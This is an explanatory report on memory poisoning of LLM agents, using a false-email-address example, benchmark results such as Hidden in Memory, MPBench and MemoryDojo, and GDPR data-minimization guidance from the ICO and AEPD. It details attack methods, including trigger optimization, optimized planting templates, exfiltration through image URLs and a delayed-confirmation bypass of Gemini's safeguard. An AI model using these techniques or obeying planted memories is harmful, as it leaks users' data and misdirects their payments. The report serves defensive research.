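# Data minimization as a defense against poisoned agent memory

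## What are agent memory, memory poisoning and data minimization?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as an email account or a web browser. It works in a loop, choosing an action and observing the result until it finishes the task. By default the model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers add memory. Agent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can load into its context (the text the model works from) in a later session. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that rereads the same files every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

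Memory also gives outsiders a way to influence the agent. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false facts or instructions that influence its later behavior. Data minimization, an older idea from privacy law, is the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Both ideas apply to the agent's memory store, which *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes as a store of sensitive data and a route for attacks on the agent's other data. An organization that trims this store for privacy reasons might therefore also gain some security.

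### An email assistant and a false address

Suppose an employee asks an assistant that reads, drafts and sends email to summarize the inbox. One message, from an attacker posing as a colleague, announces a new email address that the attacker controls. The assistant writes the summary and also stores the new address, because contact details are often useful. Five weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to send a signed contract to the colleague. The assistant finds the stored address and sends the contract to the attacker.

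The attacker's false address is harder to catch than an email containing a visible command, because the message doesn't order the assistant to do anything harmful. People do change addresses, and an assistant that could not learn this from email would be less useful.

Published attacks resemble this story. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a poisoned entry that lies dormant until the user requests something like sending an email, when the agent may add an attacker's address. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment instruction that an attacker plants in a supplier's onboarding PDF. According to the PDF, the procedure is valid only through June 30. An agent that reads it on May 30 and stores the payment details without the date may still apply them to an invoice on July 13 and pay into an obsolete account.

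In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built a simulated email assistant and poisoned it with a single inbound email. They planted an instruction rather than a false fact. When the user later discussed a sensitive subject such as tax or health, the assistant was to send the user's message to the attacker.

### The memory cycle

Memory works in a cycle of four steps: write, store, retrieve, act. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, puts the writing and the retrieval into two equations:

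$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t) \qquad\qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the state of the memory after session $t$, and the memory starts empty. The full record of the session is $\tau_t$, which includes every email and web page the agent read. When a session ends, the memory system applies an update $U$ to the old memory and this record. Before a session starts, a retrieval function $\rho$ uses the user's request $x_t$ to select the stored content $c_t$ that goes into the context. In this setting, an attacker changes something the agent reads, but not the software or the user's requests. That content becomes part of $\tau_t$, the update can carry it into $M_t$, and every later session draws on $M_t$ or a memory built from it.

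In a well-designed system, as Du describes it, the update not only appends text but also summarizes, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. A poisoned entry may therefore differ from what the attacker wrote. The assistant in the example would probably keep a line such as "new address for the colleague" and drop the rest of the email. According to Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, a write to memory can start with an explicit instruction from the user, an automatic summary of a conversation, an observation of the environment, or sharing between agents. The false address enters as an observation, without any decision by the user.

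After storing an entry, the system indexes it and may merge it with others or eventually remove it. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the entries that best match it by meaning or keywords, and some systems also consider how recent or important each entry is. The model then uses the retrieved entries to act on the request, though it can ignore any that look irrelevant or conflict with other evidence.

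Lin and colleagues add two phases, sharing and forgetting. Sharing matters because poisoned content can be copied or rewritten into new memory entries, which is called propagation. If the assistant later writes a project summary that includes the false address, deleting the original contact entry leaves the address in the summary.

### Four kinds of store

Das and colleagues ran their attack against four common designs, and the false address would fare differently in each.

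The simplest design keeps the full conversation history in the context, with no step that selects what to retrieve. The attacker's email stays there with everything around it until the context window fills up and the oldest text drops out.

A second design cuts past conversations into chunks, 512 characters long by default in their setup, and makes them searchable by meaning. For each new message, the system adds the eight chunks closest in meaning to the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The false address resurfaces only if its chunk is one of those eight when the employee mentions the contract.

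Other systems store extracted facts. In Mem0, a widely used open-source framework, a separate language model reduces each turn of the conversation to short statements, and the system retrieves the ten most relevant. Mem0 also reconciles new facts with old ones, which could make matters worse in the example because the real address and the false one contradict each other. Du recommends preferring the newest record to handle stale entries, but a system that followed only this rule would replace the real address with the attacker's. Du pairs the rule with source attribution, which ranks what the user stated above what the agent inferred. This would favor the real address if the employee had supplied it.

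The last design is an explicit list of things to remember, which the agent edits through a dedicated tool. At every turn, the whole list goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. A user can read the list and may notice a wrong address, but a poisoned entry reaches the agent every time without having to be selected by a retrieval step. Das and colleagues told their agent to update the list when the user said to "remember" or "save" something, but their attack emails still got entries onto it.

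### How poisoning differs from an injection that ends with the session

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page, so that the agent will follow them. The attack ordinarily lasts only one session. For example, an email might tell the assistant to forward the inbox. Whether or not the assistant complies, the email leaves the context when the session closes, and the next session starts without it. Memory poisoning often uses an injection to get something stored, but the damage comes from the stored entry, which need not contain an instruction, as the false address shows.

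A long history becomes memory and can be poisoned once the system brings it into the next session. A larger context window alone does not create this problem because, as Lin and colleagues point out, its contents do not automatically carry over into future interactions.

The delay makes detection harder. The agent reads the attacker's text in one session and acts on it in a much later one, so a detector that examines one session at a time cannot observe both events. In the example, the assistant notes a contact detail in the first session and sends a document to an address on file five weeks later, and neither action looks wrong on its own.

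Models also trust text more once it is stored in memory. Das and colleagues explain that a payload first arrives as tool output, which many defenses treat as untrusted. Once in memory, it returns as part of the system prompt, which models trust much more, so it bypasses defenses designed for tool outputs. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly concludes that agents retrieve stored entries without verifying where they came from, and that existing defenses against prompt injection fail to address the problem.

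### What Article 5(1) of the GDPR requires

The main legal text on data minimization is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 5(1) sets out principles for the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process personal data, and five of these principles are relevant to agent memory.

Purpose limitation requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further for incompatible ones. There are exceptions for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. For a memory store, this implies that each entry has a known purpose and the agent does not load it for an incompatible task. For example, an agent may put an address kept for correspondence on an envelope but should not add it to a marketing list. The idea of enforcing this in software predates agents.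 Lahjouji and Colaco trace it to "Hippocratic databases", which attach purpose and consent to the data and check them at each access.

Under data minimization, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The assistant may keep the colleague's address if needed to send mail, but it should not keep a remark in the same email about the colleague's illness. A contact list without the addresses its purpose requires would not be "adequate", so the principle does not simply favor the smallest possible store.

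Accuracy means data must be correct "and, where necessary, kept up to date", and controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. A memory store therefore needs a way to find and correct wrong entries. In a sense, the attacker in the example exploits this same duty, because the false message looks like an update that would keep a contact list accurate.

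Storage limitation allows controllers to keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary". Article 5 doesn't specify how long that is. An organization can either set a retention limit (a fixed time or condition after which it must delete the entry) or remove whatever identifies the person.

The principle of integrity and confidentiality requires "appropriate security", including protection against unauthorized or unlawful processing and against accidental loss, destruction or damage. For agent memory, this means controlling who can read the store and, more importantly for poisoning, whose content can enter it. Article 5(2) adds that the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance with all of these principles, which may be difficult when a language model continually decides what to remember.

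The regulation is under revision. In the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (October 21, 2026), the member states' governments announced a common position on simplifying data protection rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. This negotiating position does not itself change the law.

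### The hypothesis as a chain

For the contract to reach the attacker, the assistant must write the false address to memory (W), the entry must survive until the day of the contract (S), the system must retrieve it (R), and the assistant must act on it (A). The probability of harm is the product of four conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(W) \times P(S \mid W) \times P(R \mid W, S) \times P(A \mid W, S, R)$$

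Researchers divide the chain slightly differently. Das and colleagues count three steps (indexing, retrieval and the harmful action) and note that blocking any one of them breaks the chain. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, divide it into writing, retrieval and utilization. Survival is a separate term here because deletion and retention limits act on it.

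The probabilities are conditional because the steps affect one another. Zang and colleagues found that rewriting attack text to make it easier to retrieve also made it less likely to survive the writing step. Measuring each step in a separate experiment and multiplying the results would therefore be a mistake, but rates measured along the same chain can be multiplied. In tests by Chen and colleagues, poison persisted in 84.2% of cases, and 59.6% of those ended in harm. The product of these rates is close to the 50.3% they measured from end to end.

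As a hypothetical example, if each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 41% of the time. A retention limit that cuts survival from 80% to 40% halves this to about 20%. But an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and attempts are independent, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Lowering one step's success rate may therefore help less than it first appears against a persistent attacker, unless the rate falls to zero, which stops the attack no matter how many times the attacker tries.

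Expected loss is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A misdirected contract may cause a much larger loss than a misdirected lunch invitation. For data minimization to defend against poisoning, at least one of the privacy principles must reduce one of the four probabilities or the size of the loss, without an offsetting increase elsewhere. The table shows which of these each principle could affect.

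| Principle | Where it could act | Possible effect in the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimization | Write; size of the loss | The assistant stores no contact details when its task is only to summarize the inbox |
| Purpose limitation | Write; retrieve | An entry stored for the inbox summary stays out of the session that sends the contract |
| Accuracy | Write; survive | The employee confirms the new address with the colleague, or corrects it later |
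| Storage limitation | Survive | The entry expires after 30 days, before the employee sends the contract |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Write; act | Only the employee can add contacts, or must approve the first message to a new address |

These effects are uncertain, and some could be reversed. Zang and colleagues fill their test memories with harmless entries because poisoned entries have to compete with them for retrieval. A smaller memory has less competition, so minimization might make poison less likely to get in but more likely to be retrieved if it does. The effect on the loss also depends on where the valuable information is stored. The contract comes from the employee's files, so a smaller memory would not reduce the harm from its loss.

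### Whom the principles protect

The European Union's GDPR was written to address a different danger, which is that the organization holding personal data might collect too much, keep it too long or use it for something else. The duties therefore fall on that organization. Article 1 states that the regulation protects the "fundamental rights and freedoms of natural persons", and recital 7 adds that people "should have control of their own personal data". Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, likewise writes in its *Data Protection Principles* that the main purpose of Article 5 is to protect the interests of the individuals whose data an organization processes.

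In a poisoning attack, the organization holding the data is a victim. An outsider deceives its agent, and the first harm is to the reliability of the stored data. Lin and colleagues distinguish confidentiality, which concerns inappropriate disclosure, from integrity, which concerns whether stored information is still reliable enough to base later decisions on. Limits on collection and retention mostly protect confidentiality. They can help integrity only indirectly, by leaving fewer entries to corrupt or less time for a corrupted entry to do harm.

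The false address shows how wide this gap can be. It is one short line, relevant to the assistant's work and necessary for sending mail to the colleague. If it were true, a careful privacy officer would have no reason to remove it. Of the five principles, only accuracy and security concern what is wrong with it, and they apply only if the entry counts as personal data, which is a separate legal question.

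The two aims can also conflict. To trace the false address back to the attacker's email, the organization needs provenance, a record of where each memory came from (such as the user, a tool or an outside document). To restore the real address, it may need earlier versions of the contact list. Both require keeping more data about identifiable people. Lin and colleagues also note that restoring an earlier state of memory can conflict with a later request to erase data.

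## How is agent memory poisoned, and how often does it work?

How hard it is to poison a memory depends first on what the attacker can reach. In early research, the attacker had write access to the memory store, or at least a user account on the same system as the victim. Someone attacking a personal assistant, such as the one in the contract example, usually has neither and has to reach its memory through the emails, documents and web pages it reads.

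### From write access to ordinary content

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can add a few records to an agent's memory or knowledge base. Each record pairs a request containing a trigger, a short phrase chosen by the attacker, with an example of a harmful action. The agent finds relevant records by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text. The attacker searches for a trigger that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the nearest records are the poisoned ones. In tests on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent, the agents retrieved poisoned records in 82% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 63%. Less than 0.1% of the records were poisoned, and the agents handled requests without the trigger almost as well as before.

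*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't require write access to the agent's memory. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on an agent that keeps one memory for all its users and treats past requests as examples for new ones. For example, to make a medical agent answer questions about patient A with patient B's data, the attacker asks about A and adds a note claiming that A's records are now saved under B. The agent follows the note in its reasoning and stores the exchange. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter notes until the memory contains normal-looking questions about A whose stored reasoning leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and imitates them. Across three agents, MINJA got its records stored in 98.2% of cases and produced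 the intended reasoning in 76.8%.

Neither attack fits a personal assistant well. Its memory belongs to one user, so an outsider would have to break into the store or take over the user's account, and an attacker who could do that might not need to poison anything. *When Agents Remember Too Much* makes this objection and assumes instead that the attacker can only send items such as emails, documents and calendar invitations. The paper's attack got content into memory this way in about 98% of attempts. An attacker who works with the victim's organization can write more convincing false messages because they know colleagues' names and current projects.

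### Planting a false memory through a document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested the outside-content route on six models current in May 2026. In its scenario, a user gives an assistant a document in which an attacker has hidden a passage. The attacker cannot see the model's internals, the system prompt or the memory, and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker wants the assistant to store a false memory about the user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server.

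They searched for one template that could carry any false memory instead of writing a new passage for every document. One language model proposed templates, a second explained why some attempts had failed, and the first revised its proposals. They could also reword the false memory to resemble the requests for which they wanted it retrieved.

The injection test used 700 cases, each pairing a document with a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. Five hundred of the false memories concerned the assistant's conversation (such as preferences and beliefs), and 200 concerned its actions (such as tool use). An attempt counted as successful only if the stored entry kept the attacker's meaning. The test covered two designs, one where the model writes memories itself through a tool and one where a separate memory manager reads the conversation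 and decides what to keep.

| Model | Conversation goals, model writes | Conversation goals, separate manager | Action goals, model writes | Action goals, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
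| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The 99.8% injection rate on GPT-5.5 is the top of a wide range and depended on the optimized template. An earlier attack that hides the false memory in a fake user review achieved only 4.2% on the same model and task. Commercial promotion and sabotage of the user's work were among the easiest goals to plant, while data theft was harder.

The software around the model mattered too. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it in setups modeled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted action goals in more permissive setups, which the researchers suggest may be due to its safety training.

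They also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public web version of each of three assistants. The attacks planted a false memory 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 times on Claude and 22 times on Kimi. These results show that deployed products are vulnerable, but they can't be used to estimate how often a typical attempt would work, because the attacks were chosen from those that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

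### From a stored memory to a harmful action

Pulipaka and colleagues measured retrieval and later behavior in a second experiment with 400 of the false memories. They placed each one among harmless memories and started a new conversation without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. Testing these steps separately from storage gave every model enough cases, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had stored only 15 of the action memories, too few to study what happened next.

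The memory manager retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests, but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a false memory was in the context of a related request, it influenced conversation in 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) of cases, and actions in 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Claude thus resisted mostly at the writing step, rarely storing a false memory about actions but usually following one that was already in its context.

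Measured end to end, from storing the poisoned memory to retrieving and following it, attacks succeeded on related requests in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for conversation goals and 3.0% to 66.0% for action goals, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, the success rate never exceeded 5%. These end-to-end rates are safer to use than the product of the rates for each stage. For GPT-5.4 and action goals, the separately measured rates (97% stored, 98% retrieved, 83% followed) multiply to 79%, which is higher than any model's actual end-to-end rate.

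The contract example belongs with the related requests because an agent asked to email a colleague has reason to look up the colleague's address. The attacker needs no special wording to make that entry relevant.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried to block the attack with instructions in the system prompt. They automatically optimized a set of instructions not to form memories from outside content, which cut the injection rate for conversation goals to 1.2% on GPT-5.5 and 6.2% on Kimi K2.6. When they let the attack adapt to the defense, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%, but stayed at zero on Claude and Gemini. Marking outside content as untrusted and adding a strict reminder worked better on Kimi, where the rate was about 3% to 5%, but the rate on DeepSeek V4-Pro was still 67% or more. A developer would therefore have to test such a defense on each model.

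Another approach was to have a second language model scan documents before the assistant read them. The best scanner was good at locating the hidden passages, with a localization score above 0.96. But these passages contain instructions to remember something, and the email with the false address does not, so such a scanner might find nothing in that email.

### Poison without a command

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* centers on the difference between commands and plausible facts, and sorts attacks by how content gets into memory. It identifies four write channels: explicit instructions to remember something, summaries of sessions that have ended or grown too long, standing policies in the system prompt (such as saving whatever seems important), and reusable skills, which are procedures the agent stores after completing a task.

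Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the models, which confuse instructions with data and lose track of which source a statement came from. Two more are in the prompts, which set vague criteria for saving and lack an instruction to separate trusted from untrusted sources when summarizing. The other five are in the surrounding system. For example, the system doesn't check an entry after the decision to save it, and an attacker can pad a message until its length triggers a summary. An agent that refines its own skills can also reinforce a poisoned step, because each run without an error appears to confirm it.

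The accompanying benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases, which the researchers ran on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, a judge model checked whether the attacker's content was in memory. The researchers then made a related request in a new session and checked whether the agent's response reflected the poison. They calculated the second rate only over cases in which the first step had succeeded, so multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that worked from end to end. (The paper calls the first rate "attack success rate", but it corresponds to the injection rate as defined here.)

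| Attack | OpenClaw: stored × followed = overall | HERMES: stored × followed = overall |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a user's reply | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Repetition, so that a summary includes it | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
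| Fake record of a past success | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

Attacks that plant a plausible false fact, such as the false address, almost never worked on OpenClaw but worked in more than a quarter of attempts on HERMES. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and its memory reaches the threshold for summarizing more easily. It also loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool.

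This is consistent with the idea that an agent which saves and loads less is harder to poison, but it is not strong evidence, because the two agents differ in several ways and the experiment did not vary the saving policy alone. The absolute rates may also differ in real use. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers labeled the attacker's text as untrusted, which may have made both agents more cautious than they would be in practice.

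The researchers also tested four existing prompt-injection detectors. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as a guard. It caught 67.7% of the poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.4% of attacks with explicit wording or repetition, but 42.5% of those that look like ordinary facts or records. CommandSans caught 52.3% of attacks but also flagged 45% of harmless inputs, and DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks.

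After the detector PIGuard was retrained on poisoning attacks, it caught 47.7% of them, up from 38.3%, but still missed more than half. Its detection rates for the two kinds of attack became about equal, partly because it got slightly worse at catching the explicit ones.

The paper concludes that defenses against memory poisoning must work when the agent writes to memory, rather than when it takes in outside content. A false network policy may look genuine in a document, but the system can still check whether the agent should be storing network policies at all. As the simplest first line of defense, the paper recommends precise, narrow rules about what an agent may save. This is close to data minimization, although the paper justifies it by security rather than privacy.

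### One poisoned tool result, followed over many tasks

*MemoryDojo* measures how many later tasks poison affects, whereas a single follow-up request shows only whether poison can influence an agent. It uses 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that an agent performs in separate sessions with a shared memory. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack. In one session, normally the first, the attacker adds a passage to one result that a tool returns to the agent. The attacker does nothing more while the agent continues with its ordinary tasks.

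The benchmark follows the poison with four main measures. The insertion success rate is the share of runs in which the memory contains the poison after that session. The retrieval success rate is the share of later sessions in which the system retrieves some of it. The last two measures concern behavior. With $N$ runs, let $n_j$ be the number of sessions that follow the poisoned one in run $j$, and $s_j$ the number of those in which the agent carries out the attacker's objective. Behavioral reach (BR) and task-level behavioral reach (BRT) are then:

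$$\text{BR} = \frac{\text{number of runs with } s_j \ge 1}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{BRT} = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_N}{n_1 + \dots + n_N}$$

BR is the share of runs in which the attacker succeeds at least once after the poisoned session, and BRT is the share of all later tasks in which the attacker succeeds. Suppose there are ten runs with five later tasks each, and the attacker succeeds in one task per run. BR is then 100% and BRT is 20%. BR is more useful when one success is enough, as with a misdirected contract. BRT is more useful for an attack that does a little harm each time, such as copying every invoice to an outsider.

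The main comparison uses the 93 trajectories whose tasks stay within one domain, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. The researchers first used a plain passage, then had another model optimize it for each memory system using feedback from practice runs. Each cell in the table gives the result for the plain passage and then for the optimized one.

| Memory system | What it stores | Insertion | Retrieval | BRT | BR |
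|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | Graph of entities and relations | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | Memory in several tiers | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
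| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

Insertion is close to 100% in every system except Mem0, partly because the benchmark counts even a recognizable fragment as a success. Mem0's fact extraction may remove some of the poison. But insertion is a poor guide to what happens afterward. Graphiti stored the optimized passage in every run, yet its BRT was the lowest of the five. In a banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the plain passage word for word, but its search returned only facts about relations, which left the poison out.

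Optimization helped mainly after the poison had entered memory. In Letta, insertion fell slightly, but the share of sessions with retrieved poison in which the agent carried out the attacker's objective rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. In all five systems, agents exposed to optimized passages carried out the objective in a larger share of later tasks than of the sessions in which they first read the passage, so a security test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the danger. With A-MEM, the agent did so in 44.0% of later tasks and 19.4% of first sessions.

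The other 62 trajectories mix domains, and half of them also begin with a long harmless history. The poison influenced a smaller share of tasks overall in these 62 trajectories.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

Security researchers have also poisoned the memories of commercial assistants. The cases in this part are proofs of concept on the researchers' own accounts or test systems. They show what was possible at the time but don't include success rates.

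In *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (Embrace The Red, September 2024), the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. A web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction to send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server. ChatGPT sent the text by loading an invisible image whose address contained it. Because ChatGPT added its memories to each new conversation, the leak continued in later chats.

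Rehberger had told OpenAI in May 2024 that outside content could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He demonstrated the complete attack in June, and in September OpenAI released a fix that blocked the route by which the data left the app. Websites could still write to the memory, so in the chain from the previous section, the fix prevented one harmful action but did not change the probability of a successful write.

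Google's Gemini guarded against such writes by generally not using sensitive tools while processing untrusted content. Rehberger bypassed this safeguard in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025). A document caused Gemini to end its summary with a question and to save false details about the user once the user answered, because Gemini treated the reply as permission to save. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low, and Gemini showed a notice whenever it saved something. Rehberger recommended asking the user to confirm each new memory.

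Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes an attack on automatic summaries. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that can summarize each session and keep the summaries for up to 365 days. They had the assistant read a web page with hidden text addressed to the summarizing model. The assistant answered the user's question normally, but the session summary included the attacker's instructions under an invented topic. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker's server.

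The assistant used Amazon's default prompt for summaries, which included the instruction to "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation", nearly the opposite of data minimization. The researchers did not test a stricter prompt, and the hidden text might have overcome that too. They had also left Amazon's optional protection, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on its policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection.

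The security company Radware reports a similar result for ChatGPT in *ZombieAgent*. A shared file wrote lasting instructions into ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each new question.

### Attempts found in use

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant promotional claims in assistants' memories. Many of the links were behind buttons offering to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and legal services, not criminal groups. Free tools for making such links were available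 online.

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many assistants stored the claims or gave biased advice as a result. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviors reported earlier no longer worked on its own Copilot.

The method also differs from the poisoned emails and documents in the experiments because the attacker's text arrives as the user's own request. A rule that lets only the user add memories would stop it only if the system could distinguish a prompt the user typed from one that a link filled in. A provenance record would not help either if it listed the user as the source.

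Software that users install can also poison an agent's memory. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 publicly available skills (add-ons) for OpenClaw, identified 49 as likely malicious. At least one of them poisons the agent's memory with attacker-controlled content. Because this content comes from a skill the user installed, limits on what the agent saves from emails and web pages might not apply to it.

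## What do regulators and security bodies say about agent memory?

Data protection authorities advise organizations that deploy agents on how to handle the personal data in agent memory, while security bodies and cloud providers advise them on protecting that memory from attackers. Both groups recommend keeping separate memories for different users or tasks and letting old entries expire, but usually for different reasons. Spain's data protection authority comes closest to treating a privacy measure as a defense against poisoning when it suggests switching memory off for some tasks so that malicious instructions cannot persist.

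### The UK regulator's report on agentic AI

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI on January 8, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). According to NAVEX's *Key data protection considerations for agentic AI in the UK*, the ICO called the report "early-stage thinking" and told organizations not to treat it as guidance or formal regulatory expectations. Organizations must still comply with the UK GDPR, which the report discusses. In a press release, the ICO (2026) promised to monitor the technology throughout 2026 and work with developers and deployers so that they know what the law requires.

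The ICO addresses agent memory in its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, where the regulator rejects giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. An organization must have a justifiable reason, and it must define the agent's purpose before it can work out what the agent needs. The ICO sees a risk that organizations will define purposes broadly enough to cover everything an agent might do. Purposes that broad would leave data minimization with little to restrict.

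The ICO suggests choosing an agent's tools and databases carefully, having the agent ask a person before it accesses personal information, and masking personal details. It compares managing access this way to least privilege, the security rule that each user or program gets only the access its task requires.

This comparison links privacy to security only when it comes to limiting what the assistant can access. In the contract example, the assistant has to read the inbox to summarize it, so even a strict access rule would let it read the attacker's email. To keep the false address out of memory, the employer would have to restrict what the assistant may save there. The ICO does not discuss that kind of restriction under minimization.

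The ICO's stakeholders disagreed about how much access an agent should have. Many wanted detailed controls that let the user or organization choose in advance which information and systems the agent can use for a specific purpose. Some suggested that people could grant more access once the agent had been shown to work correctly. Others accepted the need for controls but preferred a more open approach, because wider context helps an agent learn, perform better and personalize its results. Some also warned that too little access to data, systems and tools would significantly limit what agents can do.

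The ICO does not fully resolve this disagreement. It restates the minimization rule but says it is unclear which technical measures will let agents meet their goals and still comply. Stakeholders expect the problem to grow as developers build more open-ended agents.

The debate is about usefulness and privacy, but poisoning is also relevant. Each additional source an agent reads gives attackers another place to plant poisoned content. Opening access gradually is less safe than it sounds, because an agent that has worked correctly for a month may already hold a poisoned entry that nothing has triggered yet.

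The ICO discusses agent memory under the principle of accuracy. Stakeholders told it that inaccurate information in an agent's memory is likely to have a significant effect across multiple decisions, whether the agent acquired it from a source or made it up. Correcting it may take anything from simply resetting preferences to a more fundamental fix in the model. UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", which fits the false address well.

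In the ICO's example, a lettings company's agent judges a prospective tenant by information that was recorded incorrectly by mistake. If the agent draws on many data sets and adds its own inferences, the company may struggle to find the original error and undo its effects. Poisoned content that has spread to other memory entries causes the same difficulty, although the ICO does not make that comparison.

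The ICO mentions memory poisoning only later in the chapter, under security. It lists poisoning the data in an agent's memory as one of several new opportunities for attack, along with distorting the agent's goals and manipulating its reasoning. For countermeasures, it refers to work such as the list of threats and mitigations by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security.

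The ICO therefore treats minimization and poisoning as separate subjects in the chapter. It does not recommend holding less data to prevent poisoning, or give poisoning as a reason to hold less. However, it suggests that the spread of agents could require closer collaboration between an organization's data protection officer and its chief information security officer, who would otherwise tend to handle the two subjects separately.

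### Spain's guide and its advice on memory

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives much more specific advice in its guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, published on February 18, 2026. Laura Pliauškaitė of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, calls the AEPD the first European data protection authority to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The guide lists possible measures, and the AEPD tells organizations to choose among them based on evidence and not to add measures for show. As PPC Land points out, the guide is not an enforcement ruling. It does not cover agents that people use in their private lives, but it would apply to the assistant in the contract example if an employer provided it.

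The AEPD divides memory into four kinds, according to whether it serves the whole organization, one processing activity, one case within that activity or one user. Designs can range from a single store, where the agent decides what to use, to memory separated by activity, case and user. The AEPD's reasons for separation mostly concern privacy. For example, login details that a user supplied for one purpose should not be available to another task that needs credentials.

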